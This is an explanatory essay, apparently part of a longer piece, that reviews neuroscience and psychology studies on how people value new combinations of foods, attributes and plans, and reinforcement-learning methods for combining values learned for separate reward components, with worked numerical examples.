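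In the scanner, the participants chose between pairs of the new foods, knowing that they would have to eat their pick from one of the 78 choices. Afterwards, the researchers used an auction to measure how much each food was worth to each participant. The person names a bid and then learns a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys the food at that price. The bid doesn't affect the price, so it is best to bid what the food is worth to you. Someone who values tea jelly at £2 but bids £3 might have to buy it for £2.50, and if they bid only £1, they might miss the chance to buy it for £1.50.

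### Evidence that people imagine the ingredients

The researchers wanted to know whether people who think about tea jelly use their separate memories of tea and jelly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, cannot show the activity of single nerve cells. The researchers therefore relied on repetition suppression, an effect in which a group of cells usually responds less strongly when it has just responded to something similar. If imagining tea jelly activates the cells that represent tea, the brain should respond less to tea jelly right after tea than right after avocado.

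For this part of the experiment, the researchers selected two new foods for each participant, made from four ingredients that the participant liked. The participants learned to associate each new food and each ingredient with two abstract shapes. In the scanner, they saw only the shapes and vividly imagined the taste, smell and texture of the matching food, so seeing similar pictures could not have caused the suppression.

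In the first of three scanning sessions, the medial prefrontal cortex, in the middle of the front of the brain, responded less to a new food after one of its ingredients than after an unrelated food (p < 0.001). So did the hippocampus, which is important for memory (p = 0.010). The ingredients also seemed to have become linked with each other. The medial prefrontal cortex responded less to tea after jelly than after an unrelated ingredient, although the two had no connection before the experiment. This link was stronger in participants who were willing to pay more for the new foods, even after the researchers controlled for the value of the ingredients (r = 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus).

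A single taste seems to make this process less necessary. The suppression between a new food and its ingredients was weaker in people who had tasted the new foods. This difference was clear in the hippocampus but fell just short of statistical significance in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.053). The suppression also weakened after the first session in people who had tasted nothing, even though they became faster and more accurate at the task. The researchers suggested that repeated imagining had given the brain a separate representation of the new food, so it no longer needed to build one from the ingredients.

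If they are right, someone who keeps thinking about a plan may store a value for it before carrying it out. In Byrnes's terms, the database could gain an entry from imagination alone. But the suppression shows how the brain represents a food and does not directly measure a stored value. The comparisons over time and between groups also used small samples, and their one-sided tests made it easier to reach significance.

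The experiment does not identify the combining rule. The brain has to use both ingredients whether it takes the sum, average, minimum or maximum of their values or imagines how the mixture tastes, so all of these methods could produce the same suppression. The researchers controlled for the ingredients' values in their correlations, but did not fit a rule that predicts the price of a new food from those values.

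### Adding up nutrients

In *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty fit a rule for valuing a food from its nutrients. While in a brain scanner, 23 people bid between $0 and $3 for each of 56 foods, four times per food. They did not know that they would later be asked to estimate how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamins, sugar and sodium each food contained.

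The researchers then tried to predict each person's average bids with a weighted sum of these estimates. They fitted the weights to 55 foods, predicted the bid for the remaining one, and repeated this for every food. The best of the 64 possible selections of nutrients was fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. It predicted bids better than chance, even after correcting for the 64 models tried (p < 0.01). It also predicted them better than actual nutrient content or calories did, which suggests that people value a food partly by what they believe is in it.

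However, participants said they did not know an average of only 1.4 of the 56 foods, so they could have looked up a stored value for almost all of them. A formula may predict people's values even if they did not use it to reach those values. Suzuki and colleagues also left open the possibility that people combine nutrients non-linearly, and that past experience with a food affects its value too.

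The nutrient model has a consequence for foods like tea jelly. Participants rated the density of each nutrient, meaning the amount per unit of weight, so the model has the form

$$V=b+\sum_k w_k d_k$$

where d_k is the density of nutrient k and w_k is its weight. If a food is half A and half B by weight, each of its densities lies halfway between those of A and B. Its predicted value is then

$$V_{AB}=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{d_{k,A}+d_{k,B}}{2}=\frac{V_A+V_B}{2}$$

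A sum over nutrients is therefore an average over ingredients. If avocado is worth 3 and raspberry 4, a smoothie made of equal weights of each is worth 3.5 under the model. Suzuki and colleagues did not test mixtures, but the calculation shows how the same person can both add and average. Which one applies depends on whether the parts are nutrients or ingredients, and on whether the person is valuing a fixed portion or all the food on the table.

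#### Where the brain might do the adding

Suzuki and colleagues also looked for information about nutrients in patterns of brain activity while people were valuing a food. They found information about all four nutrients in the lateral (outer) part of the orbitofrontal cortex but none in the medial (inner) part. Both parts carried information about the food's overall value. Activity in the medial part was also more closely related to activity in the nutrient areas during valuation. The researchers concluded that the lateral part represents the nutrients and the medial part combines them.

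This division of labour may not hold for other kinds of attributes. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* reports that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the medial orbitofrontal cortex, carried information about every attribute in its experiment: the tastiness and healthiness of foods, the fairness of a payment, and the amounts it gave to oneself and to another person. The two results need not conflict, because tastiness is already close to a value, while fat content is a fact about the food. Also, failing to detect nutrient information in the medial part is only weak evidence that it is absent there.

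### Separate values for each hand

An experiment on two-handed choices gives more direct evidence that people can learn values for parts and add them. On each of 300 trials, 16 participants chose one of two shapes with the left hand and, at almost the same time, one of two other shapes with the right. Each shape had its own chance of bringing a reward, and that chance changed slowly during the experiment. Participants saw each hand's winnings separately.

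The researchers compared two ways of learning. A joint learner stores one value for each of the four combinations of shapes. A decomposed learner stores one value for each shape and adds them:

$$Q(a_L,a_R)=Q_L(a_L)+Q_R(a_R)$$

Suppose the left hand wins with a circle while the right hand chooses a square. The decomposed learner also raises its value for the circle with a diamond, whereas the joint learner changes only its value for the circle with the square. The decomposed learner fitted the choices of 15 of the 16 people better than the joint learner did. The Bayes factor measures how much better one model explains the data than another, and its logarithm over the whole group was 572, where 4.6 is conventionally enough to be decisive.

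In the ventral striatum, each side of the brain also responded more to the prediction error of the opposite hand. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that best explained blocking and overexpectation in animals, which computes a single error from the total reward. But those animals received one reward for all the cues, while these participants could see what each hand had earned, so they had no need to divide one error among several parts.

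The researchers had told participants that the hands earned their rewards independently. With only two shapes per hand, both kinds of learner had to store four values, so adding saved no memory. In another experiment, where the hands did not earn rewards independently, people's choices fitted the joint learner better. People can evidently use either method, but we cannot tell from these results how they discover which one a situation requires.

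### When the value belongs to the whole

*Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* calls these two methods elemental and configural evaluation. Elemental evaluation combines the values of separate attributes, while configural evaluation gives the whole option a value based on its particular combination of attributes.

Some problems need configural evaluation because, as in negative patterning, no sum of separate values gives the right answer.

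Pelletier and Fellows (2019), in *A Critical Role for Human Ventromedial Frontal Lobe in Value Comparison*, compared 12 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the medial orbitofrontal cortex, with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 24 healthy people. The ventromedial patients had difficulty choosing between objects when the value depended on a particular combination of two attributes, but they chose normally when they could combine the separate values of the attributes.

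This result does not fit the idea that the medial orbitofrontal cortex does all the adding, because the patients should then have had difficulty with the elemental problem as well. Several regions may be able to add values, and the medial one may be active without being necessary. The tasks also differ, since adding the learned prices of two attributes is similar to mental arithmetic, while a person who bids for a snack may never think of a number for its protein. With only 12 patients, the study could also have missed a small difficulty with adding.

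#### A closer look at the task

In *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues later gave a version of this task to healthy people. The objects were "fribbles", invented creatures with a body and four appendages. In the configural condition, participants learned the price of each whole fribble. In the elemental condition, a half-transparent mask covered all but one of the appendages during training, and participants learned the price of the uncovered one. The masks were then removed, and participants had to add two prices to value the whole fribble.

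In the final brain-imaging sample of 42 people, valuing a configuration involved the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the perirhinal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects by their combination of features. In both this sample and a separate behavioural one, people moved their eyes between the attributes differently in the two conditions.

The elemental condition is closer to the problem of an untried plan, because participants had to value a whole after learning about its parts one at a time. In the configural condition, they had practised the price of every whole fribble 30 times. The patients may therefore have had trouble learning, recalling or comparing the values of familiar wholes, so their difficulty with configurations is little evidence about how people value a whole for the first time.

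Pelletier and colleagues also told participants to add the prices in the elemental condition, so the participants' success shows that people can add when asked. However, the researchers excluded three of the 42 people in the behavioural experiment who made large errors in this condition and, despite the instruction, seemed to price the fribbles by only one of the two relevant appendages.

People with damage to this region still seem able to rank options. According to the review *Economic and social values in the brain*, some studies found that patients made inconsistent choices, but the effects were small and the patients still made decisions readily. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) asked patients to choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other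 people's but were still consistent with transitive preferences, in which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The patients could apparently still place options on a common scale, though less reliably.

#### From features to objects

People may switch from valuing the parts to valuing the whole as they gain experience. In a study by Shiva Farashahi, Alireza Soltani and colleagues, people learned the rewards of coloured shapes by trial and error. At first they relied more on values for features, such as a colour or a shape, and then they gradually shifted towards values for whole objects.

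This order makes sense because a learner meets each feature more often than each whole object, just as a person meets each part of an outing more often than the complete outing. The values of features therefore become reliable before the values of objects, although the values of objects can include interactions between features. The learner has no experience of an untried combination as a whole, so an untried combination is always at the beginning of this process.

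### Adding or averaging

If people value a new combination from its parts, they need a rule for combining the parts' values, such as adding or averaging them. A mildly good addition raises a sum but can lower an average, as with the friend who joined the trip to the café. Adding an item worth 2 to one worth 8 gives a sum of 10 but an average of 5. Researchers can therefore test which rule people use without measuring value precisely.

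In 1965, the psychologist Norman Anderson tested whether people add or average the values of parts by asking them how much they would like someone described by a list of adjectives. Two very favourable adjectives made a better impression than the same two followed by two mildly favourable ones. Adding two mildly unfavourable adjectives to two very unfavourable ones made the person seem less bad. Both results fit averaging, whereas summing the values would predict the opposite.

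But Anderson also found that four very favourable adjectives led to a better impression than two, whereas the average of equal values should stay the same however many there are. He explained this by assuming that people begin with a neutral impression, which they include in the average:

$$R=\frac{w_0s_0+\sum_i w_is_i}{w_0+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the initial impression, and s_i and w_i are those of each adjective. The formula reproduces both of Anderson's findings. If s₀ is 0 and every weight is 1, two adjectives worth 8 give 16 ÷ 3 = 5.33. Adding two more worth 8 raises the result to 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4, while adding two worth 2 instead lowers it to 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

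It also predicts that adding a mild item will raise the result whenever the item's value is higher than the current result. If w₀ is 3, a single item worth 8 gives 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and adding an item worth 2 changes nothing. If w₀ is 10, the same addition raises the result from 0.73 to 0.83. With a heavy enough initial impression, an averager therefore ranks options much as an adder would. To test the formula fairly, an experimenter can estimate w₀ from how quickly ratings rise as items of equal value are added, then use that estimate to predict the effect of a mild item.

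#### When less is better

In 1998, Christopher Hsee found a similar effect with prices. In one experiment, people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware were willing to pay about $33 for it. Another group saw only a set of 40 pieces, which contained the same 24, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. They were willing to pay about $23. People who saw both sets were willing to pay slightly more for the larger one.

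The larger set should never be worth less, because a buyer can throw away the broken pieces. Averaging explains the lower price, since nine worthless pieces lower the average value of a piece, but it doesn't explain the same kind of reversal that Hsee found with ice cream, which has no good and mediocre parts to average. People who saw only one serving offered more for 7 ounces that overfilled a small cup than for 8 ounces that left a large cup partly empty. Hsee explains both results by noting that, without a comparison, people find it hard to tell whether 31 plates or 8 ounces is a lot, but they can easily see that some plates are broken or that a cup is not full.

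In 2002, John List found the reversal in a real market, a sports-card show. People who saw only one set of baseball cards bid more for ten cards in good condition than for the same ten with three poor ones added. The reversal disappeared when people could compare the two sets. In 2023, Andrew Vonasch and colleagues closely replicated several of Hsee's experiments, mostly with success.

#### Presenters and evaluators

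Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz showed in 2012 that people may use one rule to put an offer together and another to judge it. They called this the presenter's paradox. In one experiment, most people choosing a harsh penalty for littering preferred a $750 fine with two hours of community service to the fine alone. But when people each judged only one of these penalties, they rated the fine with community service as less severe than the fine alone.

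In 2014, Tobias Krüger, André Mata and Max Ihmels proposed a simpler explanation, that presenters usually see both versions while evaluators see only one. The same difference reversed the prices in Hsee's dinnerware experiment. When two options share most of their parts, a person who sees them together can ignore the shared parts and consider only whether the extra part is good.

Some of these judgements may be reasonable. Two hours of community service might suggest that the offence is minor, and someone who describes a friend as honest, kind and punctual may have run out of stronger praise. In such cases, the mild part is evidence about the rest of the combination. People are treating each part's value as a forecast of the whole's value, and averaging forecasts works better than adding them. Broken saucers could also suggest that the owner treated the other plates badly, but this can't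 easily explain why people offered more for the larger set when they saw both sets.

These findings suggest that people's choices among plans depend on whether they compare the plans or consider one at a time. Someone who compares going to the café alone with going there with a friend will probably notice that the friend makes the outing better. Someone who considers a single plan and asks whether it is good enough is in the position of an evaluator, and a mediocre part may make the whole plan seem worse. Byrnes's account of valence resembles the second case, because in his account the brain keeps or discards each thought as it comes up. If his account is right, averaging could affect which plans people keep, even if they add correctly when they compare two plans side by side.

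### Which options come to mind

People can't apply a rule to every one of the 100 million outings in the earlier example, so they first have to narrow them down to a few. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use one kind of value to narrow the options and another to choose among those that remain. Stored values, learned from how good an option has been in the past, bring a few candidates to mind. People then work out how good each candidate would be in the present situation and choose among them.

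In one simulation, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's stored value takes no time, evaluating the action for the present situation takes one unit, and performing it takes 25. If the agent evaluates all 1,000 actions, it can perform the best one, but only once. If it relies on stored values alone, it can act 41 times but often chooses badly. If it evaluates only the five actions with the highest stored values, each round takes 30 units, which leaves time for about 34 well-chosen actions. When stored values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions per round.

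To test whether people do this, Morris and colleagues created situations in which stored values were misleading. They asked 185 people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They chose a dinner and then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected immediately. Of these foods, 66 percent scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much the person generally liked them, but only 49 percent scored above the midpoint for how well they suited the situation. Of the foods people chose, 85 percent scored above the midpoint for suitability.

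In a repeat of the experiment with 105 people, how much people liked a food in general was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it (standardised coefficients of 0.34 and 0.12). A weakness of these food experiments is that the researchers did not know which foods had failed to come to mind and had to make assumptions about them.

#### Values of months

The researchers avoided this problem by using the twelve months as options. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, from 1 to 12, and then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The best answer was May, regardless of its points, but months with more points still came to mind more often. In the first of these experiments, with 324 people, each extra point raised a month's odds of coming to mind by about 3 percent, so the odds were about 40 percent higher for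 a month worth 12 points than for one worth 1 point. Points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those that came to mind.

The effect on what came to mind was small but appeared again in two further experiments. The very worst months also came to mind more often than the trend predicted, so the effect was not simply that better months were more memorable. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, value affected what came to mind when the months brought gains, but not when they brought losses. This may mean that only values learned from gains guide what comes to mind, or that people also tend to remember large losses, which would cancel the effect.

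Stored values affected which options came to mind even when people were looking for a bad one. Morris and colleagues asked some participants which dinner they would most want and others which they would least want. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a bad dinner over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a good one. People may know more foods that they like, which would exaggerate the difference. A version that used months instead of foods avoided this problem and gave a result in the same direction. However, the researchers collected the data in two batches, and the result was significant in only one of them by itself.

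All these experiments relied on people's memory of what they had considered. The options were familiar single items, such as soup or the month of May, so the results do not show how a new combination comes to mind. A person might first think of parts with high stored values and then put them together, but Morris and colleagues did not test this.

Byrnes argues that the brain needs a single number both to compare plans and to learn which ones are worth thinking of. Each task may need a single number, but the experiments suggest that the two numbers can differ.

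If the search depends on stored values, a person may never get to use a good combining rule. In the dry place from the earlier example, where it rains one day in ten, an umbrella has an average value of −0.5. On a rainy day it would add 4 to the outing, and anyone who considered taking it would see this. But its low stored value makes it less likely to come to mind, so the person may compare several outings carefully without ever considering the umbrella.

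## Combining values learned for separate rewards

The café outing brings several kinds of reward, such as taste, company and comfort, and Byrnes proposed learning a separate value for each. This division avoids some interactions. An agent can't value the rain and the umbrella separately, but both mainly affect comfort, so a single value for comfort can cover them together.

If the total reward is a sum of components, an agent can find the total value by adding the values learned for each component, as long as those values all describe the same future behaviour. If they don't, the sum can be badly wrong.

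### Adding values for a single policy

Researchers write Q^π(s, a) for the discounted future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of components R_i with weights w_i. Then

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\\&=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tR_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\\&=\sum_i w_iQ_i^{\pi}(s,a)\end{aligned}$$

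𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen after the agent takes action a and then follows π. The second line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the components tend to occur together. The result requires the same policy and discount factor for every component, but a component can depend on the situation in any way.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this result to examine an agent's decisions. In one of their test environments, an agent lands a simulated spacecraft and has separate values for landing, crashing, fuel use and several other reward components. A component can have a high value but little influence on the agent's choice if the agent will receive most of that reward whatever it does.

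Learning the components separately made training harder. The researchers started from a standard method, soft actor-critic, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Their simplest version took the lower estimate for each component. Suppose one network predicts 4 for taste and 3 for company, and the other predicts 2 and 6. The totals are 7 and 8, but adding the lower estimate for each component gives 2 + 3 = 5. This version did much worse than the standard method across eight environments. Another version used all the estimates from the network with the lower total and also reduced conflicts between the components during training. It did slightly better than the standard method overall, though its scores varied more.

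More recent systems also keep the components separate. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) trains robots using a value network with one branch per component and rules that change the components' weights. *Strategy Masking* (2025) hides some components from an agent when it makes a decision.

### The fork

Now suppose the agent learns each value as if it will pursue only that reward. It stands at a fork. Going left brings food worth 10 (reward A), going right brings company worth 10 (reward B), and either choice ends the task. The agent can also wait for one step, which brings no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

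If only A mattered, the agent could wait and then go left, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 for A. It is also worth 9 for B, because the agent could wait and then go right.

| Action | Value for A | Value for B | Sum | Highest total the agent can really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

An agent that adds the values will wait. One step later it faces the same choice with the same values, so it waits again and never gets any reward. Each 9 is correct for an agent with a single goal, but their sum includes both turns, and the agent can make only one.

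Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this example for any two rewards r₁ and r₂. The agent waits forever if γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. With equal rewards, this happens whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With rewards of 10 and 1, γ must exceed 10/11 (about 0.91), so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would go left.

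Laroche and colleagues compare this agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would break the donkey's tie, but it wouldn't help the agent, because waiting at the fork scores higher than either turn.

The general reason is that taking a maximum and taking a sum give different results in different orders. If Q*_i is the value of pursuing reward i alone in the best way, and the weights are not negative, then

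$$\max_a\sum_i w_iQ_i^*(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\max_a Q_i^*(s,a)$$

The left side uses the same action for all the rewards, while the right side can use a different one for each. The two sides are equal if a single action is best for every reward. An agent that learns each value separately is in effect using the right side for all its later decisions, so it overestimates the value of any plan that leads to a conflict between its goals.

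Laroche and colleagues proved that the agent cannot get trapped in this way if, for every reward, no action is worse than losing a turn. This condition can hold in scheduling, where working on one task only delays the others, but it rarely holds in navigation, because a step towards one goal often leads away from another.

#### Failures and successes in games

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found a case much like the fork. Their agent learned its values separately in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. From the square directly below a treasure chest, moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the episode, ruling out the gold. The agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Its gold value for moving right included gold it could still fetch afterward, and its treasure value included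 the treasure it could still collect. In a spacecraft-landing task, the same method got steadily worse during training, while two methods that avoid the problem learned to land reliably.

Adding separate values has also worked well enough to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man better than humans, as van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. One advantage is that each value can ignore most of the game. Pac-Boy, a simpler game that Laroche and colleagues used, has a maze with 76 positions, up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts, which gives about 10²⁸ possible states. But the value of one remaining piece of fruit depends mainly on where the player is, so storing it takes only 76 entries for each action.

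According to Laroche and colleagues, the Ms. Pac-Man system uses a different assumption about the future, that the player will move at random. This is unrealistic, but every component uses the same assumption, so the values add up correctly. If the agent at the fork chooses at random among its three actions from the next step on, waiting is worth 4.29 for each of A and B. The sum, 8.57, is less than 10, so the agent turns.

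The drawback is that a random walker near a ghost is likely to bump into it. In Pac-Boy, where eating fruit gives a reward of 1 and touching a ghost gives −10, an agent with these values was bad at collecting fruit near the ghosts. Agents whose components each assumed their own best policy got stuck when the discount factor was high. When it was low, they scored well, but a little noise made their results unstable.

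### Making the values agree about the next action

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design with a separate learner for each reward. Each learner reports its value for every possible action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The learners correct their values after each step:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\,]$$

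This is the temporal-difference rule with values for actions instead of states. Q-learning and Sarsa differ in which next action, a′, they use in the update. In Q-learning, each learner uses the action that is best for its own reward, which produces the endless waiting at the fork. In Sarsa, all learners use the action that the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent's policy is globally optimal if every learner uses Sarsa, but not if they all use Q-learning.

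When the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, the values Sarsa learns include the results of those random actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied a third option, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), in which all the learners use the action with the highest sum. They proved that drQ converges to the best policy and to the correct value of each component if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

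For the fork, suppose the agent goes left when left and right have the same score, and that the Sarsa agent chooses at random 10 percent of the time. The methods give these values for waiting:

| Next action in the update | Waiting, A | Waiting, B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each reward separately (Q-learning) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Action really taken (Sarsa) | 8.66 | 0.31 | 8.97 |
| Highest sum (drQ) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

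Both Sarsa and drQ make the agent turn left, because 10 is more than either sum.

#### When priorities change

These corrected values depend on the agent's current priorities. Suppose a corridor leads to the fork. At the corridor's entrance, the agent can go in, which takes one step, or take a side door to company worth 3. An agent that always turns left at the fork values going in at 9 for A and 0 for B.

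Now the agent has eaten and wants only company, so the weight of A drops to 0. By its stored values, going in is worth 0 and the side door is worth 3, so it takes the side door. It would have got 9 by going in and turning right. The values still add up correctly for the old policy, but they don't measure what the agent could achieve with a new one.

This matters for Byrnes's proposal because hunger, tiredness and loneliness change the weights of a person's rewards several times a day. If the brain learns each component's value from the person's usual behaviour, combining those values with new weights will give the value of continuing to behave as usual.

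### Successor features

An agent can partly solve this problem by remembering several policies. In 2017, André Barreto and colleagues published a method for this, called successor features with generalised policy improvement. The agent describes each step by a list of features φ_i, such as the amount of food or company it brings, chosen so that the reward in every task is a weighted sum of them. For each policy π that it has learned, it stores the discounted amount of every feature it can expect:

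$$\psi_i^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

These amounts are the successor features. If the features are the reward components, they are simply the component values Q_i^π, but the agent now has a set of them for each old policy. When it gets new weights, it can immediately calculate what every old policy is worth under them. It then chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a\;\max_k\;\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

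For each action, the agent estimates the value of taking it and then following whichever old policy is best for the new weights. It takes the action with the highest estimate. It repeats this at every step, so it can switch between old policies.

Suppose the agent in the corridor remembers one policy that turns left and another that turns right. Going in brings 9 of A and 0 of B under the left-turning policy, and 0 of A and 9 of B under the right-turning one. If only B counts, going in is worth 9 under the right-turning policy, so the agent correctly ignores the side door. When the stored values are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as every old one from any starting state.

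The new policy isn't always the best possible one. Suppose the fork also has a middle path that brings 6 of A and 6 of B, the side door now brings 5 of each, and both rewards have a weight of 1. At the fork, the agent would correctly choose the middle path, worth 12, over either turn, worth 10, even though neither old policy takes the middle path. But at the entrance, it values going in at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because each old policy would turn left or right at the fork, and it values the side door at 10. It therefore takes the side door, although going in and taking the middle path would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

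The method can evaluate an unfamiliar action followed by familiar behaviour, but it undervalues a plan that requires unfamiliar behaviour later on. If the agent had also learned a policy for equal weights, it would have known about the middle path. The method also can't evaluate a reward that is not a weighted sum of the stored features, such as a bonus for equal amounts of food and company, unless the agent has recorded that as a feature too. If somebody blocks the left path, the successor features of every policy that used it will be wrong.

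### Tasks with alternative goals

For some tasks, the agent can calculate the best value exactly from the best values for simpler tasks. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) studies tasks in the same environment that differ only in the rewards for the final states. The environment must be deterministic, so that each action always has the same result. For an "A or B" task, such as reaching either food or company, the reward for each final state is the larger of its rewards in the two separate tasks.

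The best value of an action in the combined task is then the larger of its best values in the separate tasks. To see why, let c be the reward that the agent collects on a path before it reaches the end, and r_k the final reward in task k. Then

$$\max_{\text{paths}}\,\bigl[\,c+\max_k r_k\,\bigr]=\max_k\,\max_{\text{paths}}\,\bigl[\,c+r_k\,\bigr]$$

Both sides equal the highest number in the same table, which has a row for each path and a column for each task. The agent gets the same answer whether it searches by row or by column first. At the original fork, waiting is worth 9 under this rule and turning is worth 10, so the agent turns.

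The restrictions are necessary. Suppose an action leads to food or company with equal probability, and each is worth 10. The action is worth 5 in the food task and 5 in the company task, so the rule gives 5. But if the agent accepts either reward, the action is worth 10. The rule also fails if an agent can collect rewards on the way. Suppose a path passes food worth 10 and ends in company worth 10, with no discounting. The path is worth 10 in each separate task, so the rule gives 10. In the combined task, where each step earns the larger of its two rewards, the path is worth 20.

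#### A rule between the average and the maximum

This exact result grew out of work by Emanuel Todorov, who proved a similar one in 2009 for a type of task in which the agent pays a cost for departing from a default policy. In the version that van Niekerk and colleagues use, a temperature τ sets the size of this cost. If the weights w_k add up to 1, the combined value is

$$Q=\tau\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{Q_k/\tau}$$

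The final rewards of the combined task must follow the same formula. The formula works because the penalty replaces the usual maximum over actions with an average of exponentials. This makes the equation for e^{Q/τ} linear, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

Suppose the two stored values are 3 and 5, with equal weights. At a temperature of 10, the formula gives 4.05, which is close to the average. It gives 4.43 at a temperature of 1 and 4.93 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the result approaches the maximum, and the weights stop affecting it. The stored values also depend on the temperature, so an agent must learn and combine them at the same temperature.

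Van Niekerk and colleagues demonstrated the method in a video game. Their agent had learned several policies from the images on the screen, and it could combine them to solve new tasks without further training.

### Tasks with joint goals

Tasks that require both A and B are harder. In 2018, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues proposed averaging the two value functions to estimate values for a task whose reward is the average of the two rewards. Van Niekerk and colleagues explain that this works approximately if the goals partly overlap. In Haarnoja's setting, the average never underestimates the true value and overestimates it by at most a correction term, which is larger where the best policies for A and B choose different actions.

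The average of two values is half their sum, so both rank actions the same way. At the original fork, with no cost for departing from a default policy, averaging gives waiting a value of 9 and either turn a value of 5, so the agent waits forever. Haarnoja's result doesn't prevent such errors, but it shows where to expect them. If A and B were in nearly the same place, the same actions would be good for both, and the average would be almost right.

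#### Bounds on the error

Two 2023 papers extended these results to a much wider range of tasks. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues allow random events and rewards at any step. They can't calculate the exact value of a new task, but they prove that a simple combination of the old values gives an upper or lower limit on it.

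The table applies some of their bounds to the corridor with the middle path. The best value of going in is 9 for either A or B alone.

| New task | Reward at each step | Bound on the best value | Bound for going in | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | larger of the two | at least the larger old value | at least 9 | 9 |
| A and B | smaller of the two | at most the smaller old value | at most 9 | 5.4 |
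| A plus B | sum | at most the sum of the old values | at most 18 | 10.8 |
| Avoiding A | minus A | at least minus the old value | at least −9 | 0 |

These bounds are sometimes enough to make a decision. For A plus B, the two old policies show that going in is worth at least 9, and the table shows that it is worth at most 18. The agent should therefore go in if the side door is worth 8 and take the side door if it is worth 20. If the side door is worth 10, the agent needs to know more about what happens at the fork.

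The table gives only one side of each bound. Adamczyk and colleagues also derive the other side, but it contains a correction that is the value function of another task. The agent would have to learn that value function first, which removes some of the benefit of reusing old values.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function*, avoid this by using the prediction errors of the combined estimate. Let Q be any estimate, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state according to that estimate. The expected error is

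$$\Delta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')-Q(s,a)$$

If Δ_min and Δ_max are the lowest and highest errors anywhere, the true best value Q* satisfies

$$r+\gamma\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,V(s')+\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)\le Q^*(s,a)\le r+\gamma\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,V(s')+\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)$$

They prove this for agents that are penalized for departing from a default policy. At the original fork, with a penalty close to 0, the separate values of waiting add up to 18. After waiting, the agent is at the fork again and still expects 18, which is worth only 16.2 after discounting, so the error is −1.8. The errors for turning left or right are 0, so the true value of waiting must be between 0 and 16.2. It is 9.

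Neither component's error would reveal this problem. For A, waiting is worth 9 and leads to a state worth 10, which is 9 after discounting, so the error is 0. The same is true for B. An agent can notice that its two predictions can't both come true only if it computes an error for the total.

It can also use that error to improve the estimate. If it replaces 18 with 16.2 and repeats the calculation, the value of waiting falls to 14.58, then 13.12, 11.81, 10.63 and 9.57. Turning then has the higher value, and the next update gives the correct 9. The sum is therefore a usable starting point for learning, even though it is a poor final answer. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni report that limiting estimates with their bounds during training helped agents learn in simple environments. They left larger tests for later work.

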